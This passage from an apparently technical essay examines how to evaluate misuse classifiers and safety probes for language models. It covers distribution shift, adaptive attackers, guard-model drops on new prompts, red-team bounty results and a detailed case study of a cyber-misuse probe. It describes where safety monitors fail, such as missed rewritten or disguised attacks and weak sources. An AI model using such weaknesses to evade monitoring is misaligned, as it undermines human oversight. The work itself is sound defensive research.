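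The same reasoning applies to adding more labels. Anglin calculates the margin of error for a classifier with 90% recall, tested on 400 positive texts with a correlation of 0.1. The margin is 4.3 percentage points if each author wrote 10 of the texts, and 9.3 if each wrote 50. In Qiu's data, going from five to ten problems per template reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%. If experts can label another 200 examples, new requests are a better use of their time than more versions of the old ones.

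## When deployed traffic differs from the pool

Every upper bound so far applies only to examples produced by the same process as the test examples. If the developer draws the test set at random from the labelled pool, the bound covers further examples from the same red-teamers, generating models and topic lists. It doesn't cover requests from real users if those differ from the pool. Changing the split ratio can't help, because it affects only how precisely the test measures the error on the pool.

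Traffic may contain the same kinds of request as the pool in different proportions, which the developer can correct for with existing examples. New kinds of request may also appear after the developer has collected the pool, and people may change their requests because of what the classifier blocks. Existing examples are not enough to correct for either of these changes.

### A different mix of known kinds

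Miss rates can vary a lot between kinds of request. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, describe a classifier for reviewing logged conversations. With one threshold for all requests, it missed 12% of harmful requests about grooming and 39% of those about chemical weapons. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten.

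Suppose a test set contains 900 plain attacks and 100 rewritten ones, and a classifier has the same miss rates as this probe. The measured miss rate is 12%. If half of all harmful traffic consists of rewritten attacks, the true rate is 25.5%. The developer can correct the estimate by giving each test example the weight

w = (share of its kind in harmful traffic) / (share of its kind in the harmful test set).

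The developer then uses these weights to calculate the miss rate, as in stratified sampling. Here each plain attack has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each rewritten one a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5.

The correction costs precision, because the result now depends heavily on 100 examples. The effective sample size is approximately

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is 360 instead of 1,000. If only 10 of the 1,000 test examples were rewritten attacks, it would be 40. A developer who can predict the mix before splitting the pool can avoid most of this loss by holding out more of the kinds that matter. With 500 test examples of each kind, the standard deviation of the corrected miss rate would be 1.3 percentage points instead of 2.5.

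Reweighting assumes that plain attacks in the traffic are as easy to catch as plain attacks in the pool, and it can't cover a kind of attack that has no test examples. The developer also needs to know the mix of harmful traffic, which the classifier's flags don't reveal. If the mix is unknown, the developer can publish a separate bound on the miss rate for each kind, since no mix can have a higher miss rate than its worst kind.

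False-alarm rates also change with the traffic. One of Fomin's probes flagged 0.8% of a set of harmless emails from the company Enron when its training data included other Enron emails, but a probe trained without Enron emails flagged 17.4%. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and the systems flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic. A changed false-alarm rate is easier to fix than a changed miss rate. Almost all live traffic is benign, so the share that the classifier flags is a rough upper limit on the false-alarm rate, and measuring that share requires no labels.

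### New kinds of request

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A random split of the same data would have hidden most of this rise, because the training set would have included jailbreaks from every month.

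The exact figures depend on a simulation. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are random draws from 76 known ones, weighted by how users of a jailbreak-sharing website were voting at the time. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, so real attacks could change faster.

They also tried retraining the detector every week. It classified each week's prompts before training on them, so every prompt served first as a test example and then as a training example, much as in progressive validation. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% without retraining. It did equally well whether it was trained on human labels or on its own predictions. But training on its own predictions works only when attacks change gradually. When the researchers tested the detector on two types of automatically generated attack absent from the data,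 it caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks.

A classifier can also fail when the traffic stays the same. Many classifiers take embeddings or internal states from another model as input, and these can change when the developer updates that model. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that embedding drift of less than 0.01 on the paper's scale did little damage to safety classifiers, but at 0.028, AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The developer can check for this by rerunning an old test set after each update, which requires no new labels.

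### People who adapt to the classifier

If people respond to the classifier, it has no fixed miss rate to estimate. Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests a month, 900 of them easy for the classifier and 100 hard. It misses 2% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, which is 58 requests, or 5.8%.

The next month's results depend on how people react. If everyone the classifier blocked gives up and the rest keep sending requests like the ones that got through, the miss rate will be close to 100%, although no more harm gets through than before. If 300 of the people who sent easy requests switch to hard ones and the other 600 stop, only 400 harmful requests remain, but the classifier misses 160 of them. A test on the first month's requests would not have predicted either result.

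*Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a general way to describe this. Let D(θ) be the distribution of requests that people send when classifier θ is in use. The error that matters is θ's average error over D(θ). But if the developer collected the test set while an older classifier θ₀ was in use, the test estimates θ's average error over D(θ₀). *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) explains that getting from one to the other requires working out how the data would change if the model changed. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that this relationship between model and data is usually unknown, and a larger sample of old requests doesn't reveal it.

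Retraining on recent traffic helps, but a classifier that performs as well as possible on that traffic may still be far from the best one available. A 2023 review, *Performative Prediction*, describes models that are the best possible for the data their own use produces, even though a different model would have had a lower error if it had been deployed instead. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of retraining methods settles on such models, however people respond to them.

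### Guard models on familiar and new prompts

Young (2025) tested ten guard models, which are ready-made misuse classifiers that anyone can download, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The test used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly. The smallest drop was 6.5 points, for a model with just 56.2% accuracy on the public prompts.

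Part of these drops came from a change in the mix of benign and harmful prompts, not from new attacks. More than a third of the public prompts were benign, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, and most of the models handled benign prompts much better than harmful ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but Young's figures imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% of the harmful new ones, so nearly all of its drop came from the change in mix. Qwen3Guard-8B did get worse at catching harm, from about 90% of the harmful public prompts to about a third of the new ones. Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts in training but couldn't prove it, and the new prompts may have been harder.

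Ovalle and colleagues tested seven classifiers, including their own, on public benchmarks and on a new test set. Six of the seven had lower average F1 scores on the complete benchmarks than on the new test set. After the researchers removed the 16% of benchmark requests whose labels conflicted with their own definition of harm, all seven scored higher on the benchmarks than on the new test set. Their own classifier averaged 81.6% on the complete benchmarks, 94.1% after the removals, and 88.8% on the new test set. Disagreement about what counts as harmful can therefore change a score as much as new content does.

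A classifier can also do better on disguised requests than on plain ones. Mariaccia and colleagues found that LLM Guard, an open-source tool, caught 79.9% of disguised harmful prompts but only 0.2% of plainly harmful ones. For Meta's Prompt Guard, the figures were 54.5% and 4.9%. These tools seem to have learned to recognise known disguises instead of harm. GPT-4, given a short instruction to classify each prompt, caught about 87% of each kind. The probe of Kramár and colleagues did worse on rewritten attacks than on plain ones, so which kind is harder depends on the classifier. A developer therefore can't assume that testing only on disguised requests gives a cautious estimate.

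### What developers measure besides a test set

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested a finished system against new attacks. They invited 405 people to attack a guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would make it answer ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, but nobody got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but only because the software kept showing text after the classifier had flagged it, a fault that a labelled test set wouldn't have revealed.

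The people in this exercise attacked a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then built more practical classifiers and tested them on a held-out set of jailbreaks. The model refused over 95% of these with the new classifiers, compared with 14% without any. The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the prototype, so they are not evidence about the later version.

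Cunningham and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded for a given amount of effort. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
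| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but the counts are small. It and the previous generation had 14 vulnerabilities between them. If the final system were no better than the previous one, and those 14 were spread at random over the queries, it would have had at most one about 15% of the time. The queries also aren't independent.

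Results also depend on who is attacking. No participant in the reward programme found a jailbreak that worked against the two-stage system on all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A report of attack success should therefore describe the attackers' skills, time and incentives, just as a report of a miss rate should describe the test set.

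### Spending the labels when traffic changes

A developer who expects new kinds of request can hold out the newest examples instead of a random sample. If the pool covers a year, training on the first nine months and testing on the last three shows how well the classifier handles requests somewhat newer than its training data. The newest examples are probably the most useful for training, so this split gives the developer more reason to refit the classifier on the whole pool after the test.

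Holding out whole sources, as recommended for related examples, also shows how well the classifier performs on text from unfamiliar authors or generating models. The developer has to repeat this test if the classifier is switched to a different language model's internal states. Fomin's probes caught 98.9% of the attacks in one held-out dataset when applied to one model's internal states, but none when applied to another's.

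Holding out a harm type tests the classifier on harms that are missing from its training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tried this with risk topics from a public dataset. The classifier still recognised most of the unseen topics as unsafe, but its accuracy on copyright violations fell to 62.2%. This gives some reason to expect that a classifier will recognise new harms similar to those in its training data, but little evidence of how it will handle very different ones.

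The developer should also label a small, fresh sample of live traffic at regular intervals. Even 60 harmful examples can reveal a big change. Suppose the classifier missed 6% of the harmful examples in the pool, and the developer investigates if it misses eight or more of the 60. If the miss rate hasn't changed, the classifier will miss that many only 2.6% of the time. If the rate has risen to 20%, it will do so 93% of the time. Finding 60 harmful conversations takes the most work, and stratified sampling by risk score reduces that work. The developer can also use the sample to check the threshold, which Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose on their own labelled conversations.

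For adversarial tests, it often makes sense to train on more of the old attacks and pay red-teamers to write new ones once the classifier is finished. New attacks can't have leaked into training, and red-teamers can react to the classifier as real users would. More training data of the same kinds may lower the miss rate only slightly, as in the invented pool of 2,000 harmful examples. The gain can be much larger if the old attacks include a kind that the training set lacks. When Kramár and colleagues added long inputs to the training data of one probe design, its miss rate on attacks in long inputs fell from 88% to 1.3%, although training cost 22 times as much.

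Test examples also become less useful with age, as attacks change and the developer bases more decisions on the test results. The developer can then move them into the training set. For example, a developer who labels 200 new harmful examples every quarter could test the current classifier on them, publish the result with its date, and then use them to train the next version. As with refitting, the published result applies to the classifier being replaced.

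### Precise comparisons or relevant ones

Some developers prefer to keep a large random hold-out because it gives the most precise comparison between versions. Suppose two versions classify the same 2,000 harmful examples, and the newer one catches 40 that the older one missed but misses 20 that the older one caught. Its miss rate is one percentage point lower, and the standard deviation of that difference is 0.4 points. With 150 fresh examples, the standard deviation would be about 1.4 points, which is too large to detect an improvement of that size.

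Changing the test set every quarter also makes progress hard to track. If the miss rate rises from 8% to 12%, either the classifier has got worse or the attacks have got harder. The developer can find out which by running both versions of the classifier on the newest set, but the comparison will be imprecise if that set is small.

Others, including Young, think that performance on new prompts should be the main measure. In Young's study, the margin of error was 2.6 points for all the prompts and 8.2 points for the 145 new ones. The smallest drop in score from public to new prompts, 6.5 points, is within the wider margin, so the study can't confirm it, but Qwen3Guard-8B's drop of 57 points is far outside that margin. Of the nine models for which Young reports both scores, Qwen3Guard-8B ranked first on the public prompts and fifth on the new ones.

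A large random hold-out shows which version of a classifier does better on the kinds of example already in the pool. A fresh set shows how well the current version handles recent or newly written requests, though the result depends on where those requests came from. Cunningham and colleagues used their fixed set of red-team exchanges to compare designs and new red-teaming to judge whole systems, which seems sensible. If real attackers are at least as inventive as the people who wrote the new attacks, then for a safety claim it is more useful to know that a classifier catches about a third of new attacks, give or take eight points, than that it catches 90% of familiar ones, give or take two.

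## One published split examined: a 2026 cyber-misuse monitor

Reflection AI, the company behind the Beam language model, built the Iris Cyber Probe to catch people who use Beam for cyberattacks. The probe is a small network of about 350,000 parameters that reads Beam's internal states at every token. It can flag a user's request or Beam's reply. In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues published its results with enough detail about the data for a reader to work out how precise they are and roughly what would have been lost with a different split.

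### What each part of the pool did

The pool contains 65,059 conversations with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. The labels apply to passages within a conversation, called chunks. The split is close to 80/10/10.

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 52,387 | 6,390 | 6,282 |
| Conversations with harmful chunks | 24,322 | 2,544 | 2,828 |
| Labelled chunks | 1,041,072 | 117,671 | 125,605 |

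The researchers kept related conversations in the same part, which makes the parts less alike than if they had split the conversations individually. About 40% of the validation conversations contain something harmful, compared with 45% of the test conversations. If the researchers had assigned each conversation separately at random, a gap that wide would be almost six standard deviations from zero.

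The researchers used the validation set to choose among 648 configurations (108 combinations of settings for each of six probe designs), to decide which stage of training to keep, and to set the thresholds. The strict threshold flags at most 1% of the 3,846 benign validation conversations, and the loose one at most 5%. They used the test set to measure the result.

### What holding data out cost

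Alfano and colleagues plotted a learning curve by training the probe on subsets ranging from ten chunks to all 1,041,072. Detection was still improving at the largest size, so adding the 20% of conversations left out of the training set would probably have improved the probe.

The curve shows a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates up to 10%, scaled so that guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Subtracting the score from 1 and multiplying by 1.9 gives the average miss rate over that range. With all the training data, the probe scores about 0.89, which means an average miss rate of about 21%, compared with 95% for guessing.

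The paper plots the points between the two endpoints without listing their values, but the endpoints limit the average slope. If the probe trained on ten chunks did no worse than guessing, the miss rate fell from at most 95% to 21% over nearly 17 doublings of the training set. On average, each doubling therefore reduced the miss rate by at most 9% of its value. The curve could be steeper or flatter than this average near a million chunks.

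The kind of training data mattered far more than a small change in the amount. The pool combines a synthetic campaign of automated attacks, data from deployment, and conversations from two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake. A probe trained on about 325,000 chunks from the campaign alone had an average miss rate of 57% on the deployment and vendor conversations. Training on about 316,000 chunks from all the sources instead lowered that rate to 31%, while the miss rate on campaign conversations rose only from 12% to 13%.

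### How precise the test was

The test set has 25,004 harmful chunks, after the researchers merged some neighbouring ones and left out text that was neither a request nor assistance. The probe caught 65.0% of them (standard error 1.8 percentage points) at the strict setting and 93.1% (standard error 0.5 points) at the loose setting. If the chunks were independent, the standard errors would be 0.3 and 0.16 points.

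Alfano and colleagues got the larger figures by resampling the 3,619 groups of related conversations in the test set. Since the variance of a measured rate is e(1 − e)/m, dividing e(1 − e) by the square of the standard error gives the effective sample size:

- strict setting: 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.018² ≈ 700
- loose setting: 0.931 × 0.069 / 0.005² ≈ 2,600

The second figure is rough, because a standard error that rounds to 0.5 could mean anything from about 2,100 to 3,200 independent chunks.

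The design effect is therefore about 36 at the strict setting and 10 at the loose one. The average harmful conversation contains only nine harmful chunks, so some groups must contain many more than nine. In the synthetic campaign, for example, the 2,145 test conversations come from only 290 groups of about 130 labelled chunks each.

The loss of precision is much smaller when the unit is a whole conversation. At the strict setting, the probe flagged 80.2% of the 2,828 harmful conversations, with a standard error of 1.2 points. A sample of about 1,100 independent conversations would give the same standard error.

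With the grouped standard errors, the 95% upper bound on the share of harmful chunks missed is 38.0% at the strict setting and 7.7% at the loose one. Without grouping, the bounds would have been 35.5% and 7.2%. The test set is so large that even a design effect of 36 raises the strict bound by only 2.5 points.

This is easily precise enough for the paper's main comparison. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the conversation text, caught 72.7% of harmful chunks at the loose setting, though it flagged fewer benign chunks (7.2%, compared with the probe's 10.8%). The differences between probe designs are much smaller. The best four score between 0.871 and 0.884 on the learning-curve measure, each with a standard error of 0.006, and the researchers don't claim that these differences are significant.

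### What the margins leave out

The resampling kept the trained probe, the thresholds and the labels fixed. Alfano and colleagues say their intervals therefore don't account for uncertainty from training and calibration, or for any relation between conversations in different recorded groups.

The published standard error of 1.8 points leaves out variation from training and calibration. That is fine for a claim about this probe with these thresholds, but the omission matters to somebody who wants to repeat the procedure for another language model. The strict setting depends on the 38 highest-scoring benign validation conversations, and using another validation set of the same size would typically change the true false-alarm rate by about a sixth. Judging by how much detection improves between the strict and loose settings, this would change the share of harmful chunks caught by roughly 2.5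 points, which is more than the published standard error.

Relations between groups weaken any claim because they reduce the effective sample sizes below 700 and 2,600. They can also make the test too easy if one related group is in the training set and another is in the test set. The researchers checked some of these relations within the synthetic campaign. On conversations generated by Beam, a probe had an average miss rate of 14% when trained on other Beam conversations and 20% when trained on conversations from a DeepSeek model. Changing whether the tools were real or simulated, or whether the requests were direct or disguised, made much less difference.

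### False alarms by source

Across the whole test set, the probe flagged 0.98% of benign conversations at the strict setting and 5.44% at the loose one. Both are within one standard error of their targets, so the thresholds carried over well to new conversations from the same mix. The rates for individual sources are further from the targets. Each ± in the table is one standard error. The benign counts for the campaign and the two vendors are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

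| Source | Benign test conversations | Flagged, target 1% | Flagged, target 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic campaign | 1,413 | 0.21% ± 0.15 | 2.48% ± 0.70 |
| Deployment data | 1,818 | 1.32% ± 0.27 | 6.93% ± 0.60 |
| Handshake | 166 | 3.61% ± 1.42 | 9.64% ± 2.25 |
| Gray Swan | 57 | 1.75% ± 1.96 | 19.30% ± 8.57 |

At the loose setting, the false-positive rate on the deployment data is more than three standard errors above the 5% target, but the easy campaign conversations offset this in the overall rate. A company whose traffic resembles the deployment data should expect to interrupt nearly 7% of benign conversations. It should also expect more misses, since at the strict setting the probe caught 92.1% of harmful campaign conversations but only 72.7% of harmful deployment ones.

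The high Gray Swan figure comes from only 11 flags in 57 conversations. The standard error implies that these conversations provide about as much information as 21 independent ones, and a rough 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 36%. At the strict setting, the probe flagged one of the 57. Even if all 57 were independent, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be about 8%, eight times the target. The test set is too small to show whether the probe has a problem with this source.

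### Results on outside data

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents, taken from public software repositories. Alfano and colleagues ran the probe on 3,217 benign sessions from it. The probe flagged three at the strict setting and 18, or 0.56%, at the loose one. The loose setting flags about 12 times as large a share of the deployment data, perhaps because the ordinary programming in *SWE-chat* seldom resembles an attack.

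Three language models that read the text flagged none of the 3,217 sessions at the strict setting. Alfano and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean zero risk, since the 95% Wilson interval still reaches 0.12%. That limit assumes the sessions are independent, but Baumann and colleagues report that about 16% of all their sessions come from a single repository. If each repository counts as one trial, no flags in the 205 repositories of their first release would give an upper bound of 1.5%, and no flags in the 707 of their September 2026 release would give 0.4%. The programmers had also all chosen to publish their sessions, and none of the code came from private company projects.

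The choice of unit makes an even bigger difference in the test against Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade made 15,507 attempts to get Beam to carry out 88 harmful behaviours, and 1,282 succeeded. When the researchers replayed the successful attempts at the loose setting, the probe missed 87 of them, or 7%. Those 87 covered 16 of the 88 behaviours, or 18%, and an attacker who wants one of those 16 needs only one success. Shade also had no feedback from the probe, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would resist an attacker trying to evade it.

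### Labels from a language model

A language model labelled the training, validation and test sets using the same multi-step procedure. The miss rate therefore measures disagreement with that procedure's labels, which isn't quite the same as missed harm.

At the loose setting, the probe flagged 0.80% of chunks in wholly benign conversations and 21.0% of chunks labelled benign in conversations that also contained harmful ones. These rates imply that about 96% of the apparent false alarms on chunks were in harmful conversations. The researchers read flagged chunks of this kind and found that many appeared to be harmful, but they left the labels and results unchanged. If half of these flagged chunks were really harmful, the false-alarm rate on chunks would be about 6% instead of 10.8%.

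The inspection covered only chunks that the probe had flagged, so it couldn't find harm that both the labelling model and the probe had missed. Expert labels for a few hundred randomly chosen chunks from the harmful conversations would give some idea of how much harm they both missed.

### A 70/10/20 split instead

Suppose Alfano and colleagues had trained on 70% of the conversations and tested on 20%. If the number of groups doubled along with the number of test conversations, the standard errors would fall by about 30%, from 1.8 to 1.3 points at the strict setting and from 0.5 to 0.35 at the loose one. The training set would shrink by about an eighth, which is about a fifth of a doubling on a log scale.

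At the average slope of the learning curve, that loss would raise the miss rate by just under 2% of its value. The table also shows the result if the curve near a million chunks is four times as steep as the average. It assumes that the miss rates at both settings change in proportion to the average miss rate.

| Split | Missed, strict | Upper bound, strict | Missed, loose | Upper bound, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
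| 80/10/10, as published | 35.0% | 38.0% | 6.9% | 7.7% |
| 70/10/20, average slope | 35.6% | 37.7% | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| 70/10/20, four times as steep | 37.6% | 39.7% | 7.4% | 8.0% |

The larger test set would lower the bound slightly if the curve has its average slope, but raise it by more if the curve is steep, so the published split seems reasonable. The test's main weakness was not the precision of the overall miss rate, and the extra data would do little to improve the weaker results. For example, even with twice as many Gray Swan conversations, the standard error of their false-alarm rate at the loose setting would be about six percentage points.

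For the next version, changing which conversations are in the test set would help more. The probe already catches 97.8% of harmful campaign conversations at the loose setting, and the campaign supplies a third of the test set. The developer could hold out fewer campaign conversations and more of the vendors' benign ones.

### A checklist, tried on another evaluation

Medicine already has checklists for this kind of report. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, present one that adds 18 new or modified items to the existing standard for diagnostic tests. For red-team tests that find no failures, Kaur proposes a short form that includes the harm category, what counts as one trial, the numbers of trials and failures, and the exact upper bound. A reader of a report on a misuse classifier could ask:

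1. What did the developer use each part of the pool for, and did test results influence any later choice?
2. How many unrelated groups of harmful and of benign examples does the test set contain?
3. How many errors were there, and what upper bound do they give once the groups are taken into account?
4. Which sources of uncertainty does the stated margin leave out?
5. How do the results differ between sources and kinds of harm, and how many examples is each result based on?
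6. Who or what labelled the test set, and did the classifier learn from the same labeller?
7. Was the classifier still improving with more training data?

Beno's evaluation of models that judge a coding agent's actions differs greatly from the Iris Cyber Probe. Beno compared ready-made models from other companies and trained none of them, so holding out examples did not reduce their accuracy. Beno put 44 of the 106 families of related actions in the test set. Using all 106 would have reduced the standard errors by about a third, but Beno needed some families to check the labels by hand before the test.

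The main weakness is the small number of families. With the clearer rules, Jev 1.14, the model Beno chose for a product, wrongly interrupted 12 of 252 harmless actions, or 4.8%. If the actions were independent, the upper bound on that rate would be 7.6%. But Beno's interval for the improvement over the original rules was about 2.5 times as wide as an ordinary one. If the same factor applies here, the 252 actions carry about as much information as 40 independent ones, and the bound is around 14%. The test is good evidence that clearer rules reduce false alarms, but it isn't enough to promise that the model will interrupt fewer than 5% of harmless actions.

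The margins also don't account for changes in the models, which run on other companies' servers. When Beno sent identical requests two weeks apart, the share of hazards caught changed by 2.5 to 3.8 points for two of the models. Reflection AI can keep its own probe fixed, so it doesn't have this problem unless it updates Beam.

All the actions are synthetic. The language model GPT-6 wrote and labelled them, and a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, relabelled them without seeing the first labels. The two agreed on 99.9% of labels before Beno's procedure resolved the disagreements. That suggests the written rules were clear, but both models could apply a rule wrongly in the same way.

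Beno also used the test set repeatedly. The study ran 24 models on the 44 families, most of them with several versions of the rules, and Beno commissioned the clearer rules after seeing summary results. Seven models then caught between 98.1% and 98.6% of hazards, too close to rank. On 16 families written later, Jev 1.14 caught 95.6%, compared with 98.2% on the original 44. It wrongly interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions in the later families, which puts the upper bound on its rate of wrong interruptions at about 15%, even if the actions are independent. Beno had tested models on those 16 families before this comparison and describes it as exploratory.
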